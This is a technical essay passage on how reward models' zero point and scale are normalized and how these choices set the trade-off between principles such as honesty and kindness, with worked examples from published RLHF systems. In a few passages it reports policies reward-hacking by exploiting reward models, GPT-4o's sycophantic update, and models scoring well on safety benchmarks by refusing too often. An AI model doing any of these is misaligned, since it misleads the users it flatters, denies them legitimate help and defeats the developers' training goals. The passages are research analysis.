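where η is a small positive number and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected completions. If a prompt has only one training pair, the penalty is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. A gap of 4 becomes +2 and −2. A gap of 40 would cost no more, so in this case the penalty fixes the zero and leaves the unit alone.

The resulting zero depends on which completions the raters compared. In the example of the weak first novel, the blunt truth gets an honesty score of 0.5 if the only training pair is the two truths, whose scores differ by 1. It gets a score of 3 if the only pair is the blunt truth and praise, whose scores differ by 6. This dependence is harmless in an ensemble whose members all learn from the same pairs. But if one model scores honesty and another scores kindness, taking the minimum of their scores would still compare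 levels that nobody has shown to be equal.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same settings and number of passes through the data. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues treat the variance across models as uncertainty about the true reward and move the policy less where the variance is high. Their formula for the best policy divides the score by β times the variance, then exponentiates the result. Some of that variance may come from the free constants, which have no bearing on which completion is better. If real disagreement contributes a variance of 1 and the constants contribute 9, the exponent for every completion of that prompt is a tenth of what it would be with real disagreement alone.

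### Public models on the same answers

Few researchers have published the mean and spread of scores for different reward models on the same text. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test for them, shows the score distributions of 42 early reward models. A mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 would suit reinforcement learning, but models trained as ordinary classifiers usually had neither.

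The most detailed figures come from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten public models that ranked highly on RewardBench score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The table gives results for six of the models on the tokens that all ten share, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

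| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, first version | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| QRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.06 |

The means are not very informative, because all the answers belong to one prompt and each mean includes that prompt's free constant. The spreads matter more when the models' scores are added together. The first Skywork model's scores vary about 100 times as much as ArmoRM's, so ArmoRM would hardly affect an unweighted sum. Even the two Skywork models built on Gemma 2 27B differ in spread by a factor of 3.4.

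The score distributions of those two models also differ in shape. One has a skewness of 0.88 and the other 0.07. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change it, so no shift or rescaling could make the two distributions match.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings separately using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on order. It was positive for every pair of models but varied considerably. Two models from the same developer ranked different answers first, one "LOVE" and the other "freedom".

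These figures come from one-word answers, most of them nonsensical, so the spreads for ordinary replies may be quite different. At least two of the ten models, the QRM ones, were trained with quantile regression instead of the Bradley-Terry loss.

*RewardVerse* (2026) reports a similar comparison of six models that score videos. Because the models' output ranges differ, the paper maps all the scores to a range from 1 to 5 for display. Two models still score most videos near the bottom of that range and two score many near the top, so putting scores on the same range evidently doesn't make their distributions alike.

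Some researchers avoid comparing raw score gaps across models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports accuracies instead, on the grounds that each model's zero and unit are arbitrary. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues divide each model's gaps by the standard deviation of its rewards on the same dataset. They find larger normalized gaps in models with a separate scoring layer than in models that derive the reward from a language model's probabilities, as direct preference optimization does.

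Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, but the free constants can still affect the result. Suppose that the two scores for every prompt lie 1 point above and 1 point below that prompt's constant. If all the constants are equal, the standard deviation of the scores is 1 and the normalized gap is 2. If the constants have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of the scores is about 3.2 and the normalized gap falls to 0.63, although the model predicts the same preferences. Variation in the constants could account for some of the difference that Razin and colleagues found.

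### How training settings change the scores

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe training a reward model for a Chinese chat service on 221,866 comparisons. The distribution of scores was so volatile during training that they added a penalty on the squares of the two scores in each pair. Its effect is easier to see after rearranging it:

r_c² + r_r² = ½(r_c + r_r)² + ½(r_c − r_r)².

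The first term is half the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used, and it pulls the midpoint of the pair towards zero. The second term limits the gap between the two scores, so this penalty also affects the unit, as does the penalty on large scores in the previous section. A developer who tunes the penalty's weight only to make training stable therefore also sets how much the scores will count in a sum.

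Hou and colleagues' method of selecting prompts also depends on the unit of the scores. They discard a prompt if the variance of its completions' scores is below a fixed threshold. Halving all the scores would divide every variance by four, so they would discard more prompts even though the ranking of completions would stay the same.

Scores also grow with longer training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as the product of the final layer's weights and the network's internal representation of the completion. Across four seeds, the length of the weight vector stayed near 1. The average distance between the representations of chosen and rejected completions kept growing over the epochs. They attribute the growth in scores to this distance, which fits the earlier result that, when raters agree, the loss keeps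 falling as the score gap widens.

A penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch is meant to limit extreme scores. High scores for one prompt can offset low scores for another, so this constrains the constant added to each prompt's scores much less than a penalty on every pair would. It also doesn't directly penalize the gap between two scores, since a pair scored +20 and −20 averages zero. Even so, representations varied less in length with the penalty, and accuracy on difficult comparisons rose by more than 5% for models with 8 billion parameters. A policy trained with such a model wrote replies 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.

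In theory, a shift changes no prediction, so the benefit must come from how the network learns from limited data, an effect Kim and colleagues also mention. That benefit is a good reason to use the penalty, but it does not make the average score the morally right zero point for honesty.

Training may also treat principles unequally for reasons unrelated to the raters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the training update for a pair has an upper bound proportional to

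(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where d is the score gap and h_c and h_r are the representations of the chosen and rejected completions. The first factor measures the prediction error and the second the distance between the representations. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, the updates still grew with distance. Reasoning problems, in which a right and a wrong answer may differ by a single step, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

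For a linear scoring layer on fixed representations, a small training step on one pair of replies raises the gap between their scores in proportion to the square of the distance between their representations. In the previous section's simple case, a unanimous pair reached a gap of 4.6 at t = 100. If the replies were half as far apart, training would be a quarter as fast and the gap would reach only 3.1. Two replies that differ in one date are probably closer together than a warm reply and a curt one, which differ in almost every sentence. Short training could therefore produce larger gaps for kindness than for honesty, which would work against the effect of greater agreement about honesty. I know of no measurement of which effect is larger.

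Xie and colleagues correct for distance by dividing each pair's loss by the ratio of its distance to a running average. This improved accuracy on reasoning problems by more than 5%. In the simple case, if the other pair were at the average distance, the correction would raise the closer pair's gap from 3.1 to about 3.9, which reduces the inequality but doesn't remove it.

### Testing the unit against choices

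The Bradley-Terry model makes the unit of score testable by predicting that when two completions differ by one point, the higher-scoring one should win 73% of the time. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by probability and averages the difference between prediction and frequency across the groups. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number can change this error but not the ranking.

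In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where a model has to identify the one correct completion among four. They converted the four scores into probabilities and sorted these into ten bins to measure calibration. Their printed formula uses the raw scores rather than their exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since negative scores would not give probabilities. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model that ranks completions well may still have score differences of the wrong size. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic replies, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, whereas a small slip can make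 a mathematical answer completely wrong.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a large error in the unit of a contrastive judge, which is not a Bradley-Terry reward model. The judge was overconfident by 40 percentage points on RewardBench 2. Rescaling its scores by a single number, fitted across several benchmarks, cut the calibration error from 0.402 to 0.061 without changing its accuracy. A number fitted to RewardBench 2 alone cut the error to 0.023, so the best unit depended partly on the benchmark.

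Researchers often fit the unit of a reward model's scores before they measure its calibration error. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.76% for a reward model trained on real conversations, but this was measured after fitting a scale and an offset on half of the test data, so it is little evidence about the raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that one score can correspond to different probabilities of good quality for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. It also says that scores drift as the policy improves, so an exchange rate that a developer sets at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

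Even perfect calibration would not show which scale to use when adding scores, because raters can agree as strongly about a trivial error as about a dangerous one. On a benchmark with one correct answer per question, the fitted unit reflects how often the model is wrong rather than how much raters disagree, so scores need to be smaller on harder questions.

Measurements can still help a developer keep an exchange rate constant. After retraining the kindness model, the developer could score the same completions with both versions and compare the score differences between completions of the same prompt. If the new differences are consistently three times the old ones, dividing the new scores by 3 restores the old rate. This comparison doesn't show whether the old rate gave kindness the right weight.

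## How published training systems have set the zero and the unit

Anyone who trains a policy with a reward model has to accept some zero and unit for its scores. Papers on real training systems usually cover this in a sentence or two, stating which scores the developers normalized and sometimes why. In early systems, developers normalized a single reward. They later applied the same steps to several rewards at once, where the steps also determine how much each reward counts.

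### Normalizing a single reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. They normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They call this a typical preprocessing step that is particularly suitable here, because their data don't determine where the zero lies. They also trained several reward models on random samples of the same comparisons, normalized each model separately and averaged the results. Since all these models estimated the same quantity, giving them the same spread was a reasonable way to match their units.

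The choice of zero can affect behaviour in a game where an agent collects a reward at every step, because adding 1 to each reward makes longer games more attractive. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal this constant. The problem does not arise for a chatbot whose replies each get one score at the end.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, state that the scale of a reward model trained only on comparisons is arbitrary. Every 100,000 steps, they normalized the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips annotated so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of the rewards, which made this number important for stability. In most of their experiments, the annotator was a program whose choices followed the true game score.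 Choices without errors do not fix a unit, so the scale was indeed arbitrary in those experiments.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to language models. They normalized the reward model's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over completions sampled from the starting model, to keep its scale consistent across training. In one version, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random scoring layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the unit and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty.

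In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted the penalty coefficient β automatically to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the starting model. This cancels the effect of a single reward's scale, but no choice of β can set the exchange rate between two rewards.

Standardizing rewards has since become routine. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, with both computed from the rewards in a calibration dataset. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to earn high rewards with empty lines and random characters. Training became much more stable once the rewards started with a mean of 0 and a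 standard deviation of 1, although the summaries did not score better on an automatic measure.

### Human writing as the zero

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a zero with a clearer meaning. Their reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts, and after training they shifted its scores so that summaries by the people who wrote the posts averaged 0. They don't describe setting the unit. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that demonstration replies written by hired labelers averaged 0. They were free to choose the shift because it doesn't affect the training loss.

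A positive score then means that the reward model rates a completion above the average human-written one. This was a modest standard for the Reddit summaries. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter trained policy to the human ones 61% of the time, a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.45 points.

The shift also adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't remove the separate constant for each prompt. Human-written summaries could still average 0 if one scored +3 for its post and another scored −3. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt would remove these constants, and researchers have tested versions of this.

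InstructGPT had only one reward model, so nobody had to decide how to add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score. The two goals still conflicted, for example when users made potentially harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The relative weight of these goals was therefore part of the labelers' judgments, and it differed between training and evaluation.

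### Sparrow: preferences plus rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on two kinds of learned reward. A Bradley-Terry model scored replies by raters' preferences. A second model estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule on a list, which included not making threats and not repeating itself. Because the two models had different output ranges, the developers normalized each model's output with a running mean and standard deviation, then added the results without further weights.

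Christiano and colleagues applied nearly the same operation to models of a single quantity. In Sparrow, the operation also determines how much a reply must please raters to make up for breaking a rule.

The paper's text and formula suggest different exchange rates between the rule reward and the preference reward. In the text, the developers average the scores for all the rules, then normalize both this average and the preference reward. In the formula, they normalize each rule's score before averaging. The paper lists training data for 23 rules. If their scores were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 1, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the rules would count about a fifth as much against preferences as they would if the average were normalized. Positive correlation between the rules would reduce this difference.

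Running statistics also make the rate change during training. Suppose a rule's score is 1 when a reply follows the rule and 0 when it breaks it. If 10% of replies break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.3 and each violation lowers the normalized score by 3.3 points. If only 1% do, the standard deviation is 0.1 and each violation lowers it by 10 points. The only reason given for the normalization is that the output ranges differ, although a developer might want rarer violations to carry larger penalties.

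When answering users, Sparrow combined the same two models by another rule. It generated eight replies and showed the one with the highest value of

σ(preference score − average preference score) × geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

The average comes from a validation set and serves as a reference point, which in a product can change which reply wins. Suppose one reply scores 2 points above the average and has a rule mean of 0.6, while another scores at the average and has a rule mean of 0.94. The first wins by 0.53 to 0.47. If the validation set had contained worse replies and the average had been one point lower, the second would have won by 0.69 to 0.57.

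Sparrow thus weighed preferences against rules differently during training than when choosing a reply. Its developers suggest that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should eventually be adjustable during use.

### Llama 2: switching between two rewards

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used one model's score for each reply rather than adding the two. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe replies or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then converted the selected score, a number between 0 and 1, back to the unbounded scale and whitened it (standardized its mean and variance). Meta says this increased stability and balanced the reward properly against the KL penalty. The formula does not specify which scores the mean and variance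 are computed from.

The whitening comes after the selection, so it shifts and stretches both kinds of score together and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Switching between the two models compares the levels of their scores. Suppose a prompt without a tag has two possible replies. One has a safety score of 0.14, so it receives that score. The other is safe, so it receives its helpfulness score of 0.05. On the unbounded scale these become −1.8 and −2.9, so the reply that failed the safety check gets the higher score. Adding 2 to all the helpfulness scores for that prompt on the unbounded scale would raise the second reply to −0.9 and reverse the order, without changing any predicted preference about helpfulness.

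The safety model's levels had some empirical basis. More training to separate safe from unsafe replies raised the share of unsafe replies it caught at a threshold of 0.5 from 73% to 90%. At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all unsafe replies. Both models' scores also tracked human quality ratings on a seven-point scale, so reversals like the one in the example may have been uncommon. But these checks examined each model separately, so they don't show that a safety score of 0.14 is better than a helpfulness score of 0.05.

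*Llama 2* also provides evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to the unit. Raters had recorded how much better the chosen reply was, and the developers tested a loss that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. For replies rated significantly better, the required margin was 1 point in one version and 3 in the other. Average accuracy was 63.0% with the smaller margin and 62.9% with the larger, but the larger margin pushed scores further towards the extremes. The difference in accuracy was so small that choosing the more accurate version could have led to either unit.

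### Reports from 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its rewards in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies, and a safety model on replies, labelled safe or unsafe, to 106,000 prompts. Each general query belongs to one of the two datasets, and only the corresponding model scores its replies, so the two scores are never added together. DeepSeek does add rewards for correct formatting and for the proportion of words in the intended language. For reasoning problems, accuracy and format have equal weight. The paper gives the other sums without coefficients and doesn't describe normalizing the two learned models separately.

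Adding rewards without coefficients still implies an exchange rate between them. The language reward can differ by at most 1 between two replies. If the helpfulness scores of the sampled replies have a standard deviation of 3, that maximum difference is a third of a standard deviation. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3, it is more than three standard deviations, and the language reward would often determine which reply scores highest.

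DeepSeek's training algorithm then subtracts the mean total reward of the 16 replies to each question and divides by their standard deviation, so rewards have the same spread whether the question is about something trivial or dangerous. Since a single network learns from all the questions, the proportion of safety questions in the training data acts as a kind of weight, as does training time. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward models.

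Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another system that selects a reward by type of task, with learned rewards for images and text alongside rewards for checkable answers. All of them lie between 0 and 1, but that range doesn't determine how raw scores are mapped into it. Suppose three raw scores are 0, 2 and 6. The logistic function turns the gaps of 2 and 4 into 0.38 and 0.12, so the larger gap becomes the smaller one. Range normalization turns the same gaps into 0.33 and 0.67.

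Two reports on image generation standardize each reward separately before combining them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for preference, faithfulness to the prompt and compliance with constraints, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) does it for a Bradley-Terry preference reward and a checklist reward of 0 or 1, using statistics from the images generated for one prompt, and then applies weights. According to the first report, separate normalization makes training more stable because it stops any component from dominating due to its scale. Stability is an engineering goal, but whether one component should dominate depends on how important it is.

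### The same step with one reward and with two

The example of the weak first novel shows how much these procedures can matter. Suppose the policy samples the four replies from that example, and the developer z-scores honesty and kindness separately before adding them. In a second case, the policy also samples a fifth reply, E, an untrue insult that scores 0 for honesty and −2 for kindness.

| Completion | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores, four replies | Sum of z-scores, five replies |
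|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | 6 | 0.42 | 1.19 |
| B, tactful truth | 5.7 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| C, praise | 3 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| D, no comment | 0 | −1.74 | −1.02 |
| E, untrue insult | −2 | not sampled | −2.27 |

Z-scoring over four replies makes a point of kindness worth 2.25 points of honesty, and praise ranks first. Adding the insult, which ranks last, increases the spread of the kindness scores. A point of kindness is then worth only 1.69 points of honesty, and the tactful truth ranks first.

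If the developer trained on honesty alone, the blunt truth would still rank first whether or not the insult was in the sample. The early papers could therefore use whatever reference data was convenient. With two rewards, the exchange rate between them can depend on whether the reference data is annotated clips, samples from the starting model, the current batch or the replies to one prompt.

It also matters whether a system standardizes rewards before or after adding them. DeepSeek's algorithm standardizes the total, which would keep the blunt truth first, whereas the two image systems standardize each reward separately. Both methods use the same z-score formula and would be identical with a single reward.

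*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a high-variance reward can dominate a raw sum. It also warns that z-scoring gives a redundancy penalty as much influence as correctness, which should come first. The objection to z-scoring depends on a judgment about which reward matters more, and that judgment cannot be derived from the variance of the scores.

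Even with a single learned reward, developers who add a penalty of their own must set its weight relative to the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model trained on the raw score of a public reward model minus a penalty proportional to length. If the developers switched to a reward model that ranked replies identically but had scores half as far apart, each extra word would have to improve quality twice as much to offset the same penalty.

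Some developers disclose their weights and test alternatives. *SAVeR²* (2026) sums four rewards to train a model to reason about safety, and compares several ratios for three of them: non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. The paper justifies the 1:1:1 ratio on the grounds that it gave the best results on two safety benchmarks, while ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable. These benchmarks test resistance to harmful requests, and a model can do well on them by refusing too often, so they are weak evidence about how much usefulness should count.

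### Tuning outside the published formula

The normalization rule a paper states may affect the final exchange rate less than the adjustments developers make around it. If z-scoring halves the influence of kindness, a developer who dislikes the resulting replies can double the weight on kindness and restore the old rate. The developer can also change the mix of prompts, stop training earlier or choose another saved version of the policy. After such adjustments, two teams' policies could be similar or very different, whether or not the teams used the same normalization. Papers seldom list the settings that developers tried and rejected.

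*AutoRule* (2025) notes that rule-based rewards for preference learning remain largely proprietary, with few public sets of rules, so even the stated rule is unavailable for many commercial systems. It also describes OpenAI's method, which breaks safety policies into simple propositions and combines them in a fitted linear model. The weights in that model depend on the data and the target that the developers chose for the fit.

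OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how much such choices can matter. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says the relative weights of its reward signals shape a model's behaviour, but it does not publish those weights or any normalization.

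OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Before the release, its offline evaluations had generally looked good and a small user trial had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the deployment evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, so OpenAI could not tell from them that the new balance of rewards gave too much weight to pleasing the user.

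## Experiments that calibrate against reference completions and other anchors

Shifting all of InstructGPT's scores by the same amount left each prompt's own constant in place. Later researchers subtracted a separate reference score for each prompt, or asked raters for labels and amounts that comparisons don't contain. These are all anchors, points outside the comparisons that give meaning to a score of 0 or a difference of 1. To add honesty scores to kindness scores, a developer needs an anchor that means the same thing under both principles, not just a separate anchor for each.

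### The probability of beating a reference

The most fully developed method comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Any increasing transformation of the scores keeps the ranking of completions, so they ask which transformation developers should use in training. Their answer is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

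where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference completion for the same prompt.

The derivation starts from a goal. Let G be the event that a completion is good. The trained policy should produce what the starting policy would produce if it gave only good completions. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y), where π_ref is still the starting policy. A power of 1/β controls how strongly goodness counts:

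π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y)^(1/β).

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two are equal if u is the logarithm of P(G | x, y).

Wang and colleagues call a completion good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry model gives this a probability of σ(r − r_ref), in which the arbitrary constant C(x) cancels. They need the reference because their model is trained on comparisons, so σ(r) alone depends on C(x) and doesn't estimate the probability that a completion is good. A model trained on labels of "good" or "bad" would estimate that probability directly.

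The transformed reward rises almost linearly below the reference and flattens above it. If raters prefer one completion to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy under the raw reward makes the second completion 10 times as likely as the first. Under the transformed reward, the second is only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01 times as likely. If the reference is good, a person would see little difference between the two completions, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell them apart. But if the reference is poor, every decent completion almost always beats it, and the transformed reward barely distinguishes a decent completion from an excellent one.

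### Good on every principle

For several principles, Wang and colleagues want completions that are good on all of them. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities inside them, so the sum of two transformed rewards is

log σ(r_h − r_h,ref) + log σ(r_k − r_k,ref) = log(P(G_h) · P(G_k)).

This is the log probability of being good on both principles if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and the completion. Combining separate reward models requires some assumption like this, because they contain no information about how the judgments are related. If half of all people find a reply more honest than the reference and half find it kinder, the share who find it both could be anything from 0% (no overlap) to 50% (the same people). It would be 25% if the judgments were independent.

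The two judgments are automatically independent if one rater judges honesty and another judges kindness, each drawn at random from a separate group. But the product is then the chance that the first rater finds the reply honest and the second finds it kind, which may differ from the chance that one person finds it both honest and kind.

The transformation favours balanced completions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one completion beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards both sum to 4.4 points above the reference, but the products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45. If the two completions start out equally likely and β = 1, the transformed reward makes the balanced one 1.8 times as likely as the other.

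In the example of the weak first novel, the honesty scores of A, B, C and D are 6, 5, 0 and 0, and their kindness scores are 0, 0.7, 3 and 0. The table gives the product of the two probabilities for each choice of reference.

| Reference | A, blunt truth | B, tactful truth | C, praise | D, no comment | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.001 | A |
| B | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.006 | 0.002 | B |
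| C | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.250 | 0.024 | C |
| D | 0.499 | 0.664 | 0.476 | 0.250 | B |

With D as the reference, the tactful truth wins. With A, B or C as the reference, the reference itself wins. A completion has a 50% chance against itself on each principle, so the reference always scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rival that is more than log 3 ≈ 1.1 points worse on one principle has a probability below 0.25 there, so it can't match the reference no matter how much it gains on the other. A rival that gains exactly as many points as it loses also scores below 0.25. The method therefore strongly favors whichever completion the developer picked as the reference, unless another is at least nearly as good on every principle.

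The independence assumption matters only for some references. With D as the reference, the tactful truth has at least a 66% chance of being good on both principles, however the judgments depend on each other, while A and C have at most a 50% chance. With B as the reference, A's chance could be from 6% to 33%, and B's narrow win depends on assuming independence.

Subtracting a reference fixes the zero. Adding 10 to every kindness score also adds 10 to the reference's score, so nothing in the table changes. But the unit is still the size of the raters' noise. If the kindness raters had been less consistent, so that all the kindness scores were half as large, then with B as the reference, A's value would rise from 0.243 to 0.302 while B's stayed at 0.25, so the friend would get the blunt truth.

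Using the same text as the reference for both principles also doesn't make the two zeros equal. Declining to comment on a friend's novel, for example, might be perfectly honest but rather unkind. The table treats D's levels of honesty and kindness as the same starting point, though no rater has compared them.

### The reference acts as a weight

Wang and colleagues tested the method with separate Bradley-Terry models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used public datasets of 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons, half of each for the reward model and half for training the policy.

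They first trained policies on one reward at a time. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". No stock reply could serve as a reference for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 replies per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. Zero on the harmlessness scale therefore marked a safe refusal, and on the helpfulness scale it marked a reply better than 85% of the starting policy's. At every distance from the starting policy, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward. The transformed reward also led to fewer shortcuts, such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a doctor or lawyer.

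Neither half of the transformation improved results by itself in a test on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the earlier proof about shifts. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse. Omitting the reference is equivalent to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, which may be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

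Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness in two experiments that used different references. In one, they sampled up to 191 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest total, using the starting policy's median score as the reference for both properties. In the other, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They compared their method with a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best.

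The transformed sum did better than the raw sum in both experiments, and its replies more often had similar scores on the two properties. Its lead when choosing among sampled replies is informative because that procedure stays close to the starting policy, which leaves little room to exploit errors in the reward models. But the test counted a reply as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both properties, which is almost exactly what the transformed sum is designed to achieve. The result shows that the transformed sum achieves this goal better than the raw sum does, but it is weaker evidence that the goal trades helpfulness against harmlessness at the right rate.

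Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights because they see no clear interpretation for such weights. They remark that the choice of reference plays a similar role. If the reference for one property is low, most replies already beat it, so the reward for that property levels off and training concentrates on the other one. They based their references on the weights that had worked best for the raw sum. Equal weights had worked best when choosing among sampled replies, so they used the median as the reference for both properties. In reinforcement learning, the best helpfulness weight had been 0.6, so they set a higher reference for helpfulness.

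The size of this effect is easy to calculate. The slope of log σ(d) is σ(−d), the probability of losing to the reference. For small changes to a completion, one point of kindness is therefore worth

σ(−d_k) / σ(−d_h)

points of honesty, where d_k and d_h are its leads over the reference. For the tactful truth, this is about 50 points of honesty with D as the reference, and 0.45 with A as the reference. Removing the weights from the formula has not removed the need to choose an exchange rate, and a developer who picks a reference for convenience may not notice how large a choice that is.

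### Shares of raters and shares of replies

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, without taking its logarithm. This is the probability that a rater would prefer the completion to a reply from the starting policy. They average it over ten such replies by default, although one proved to be enough. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. In their tests, versions with a reference won more often than versions without one.

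They also compared methods directly, using a 2-billion-parameter language model and a very weak KL penalty. After one pass through the data, they measured how often each policy beat the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
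| Sigmoid, replies from the starting policy as references | 70.8% |

The extremely low values come from policies that had learned to exploit the reward model. Fu and colleagues say that their method does little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers can be less exact about when to stop training. Training on raw scores also avoided collapse on one of four base models.

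These tests used a single reward, where both transformations rank completions in the same order. With two rewards, dropping the logarithm can change the winner. Adding σ(r − r_ref) across principles gives the expected number of principles on which a completion beats the reference, so a near-certain win on one can make up for a near-certain loss on the other. With B as the reference, the blunt truth scores 0.73 + 0.33 = 1.06, above the tactful truth's 1.00. With C as the reference, the tactful truth scores 1.08, above praise's 1.00. In the table of products, the reference came first in both cases.

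*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also removes rater noise from the unit. It defines a completion's calibrated reward as the share of the starting policy's replies to the same prompt that the completion outscores, with ties counting as half. The calibrated reward depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of them, including a shift for one prompt or a change of unit. The paper also proves that if ties never occur, the calibrated rewards of the starting policy's replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model.

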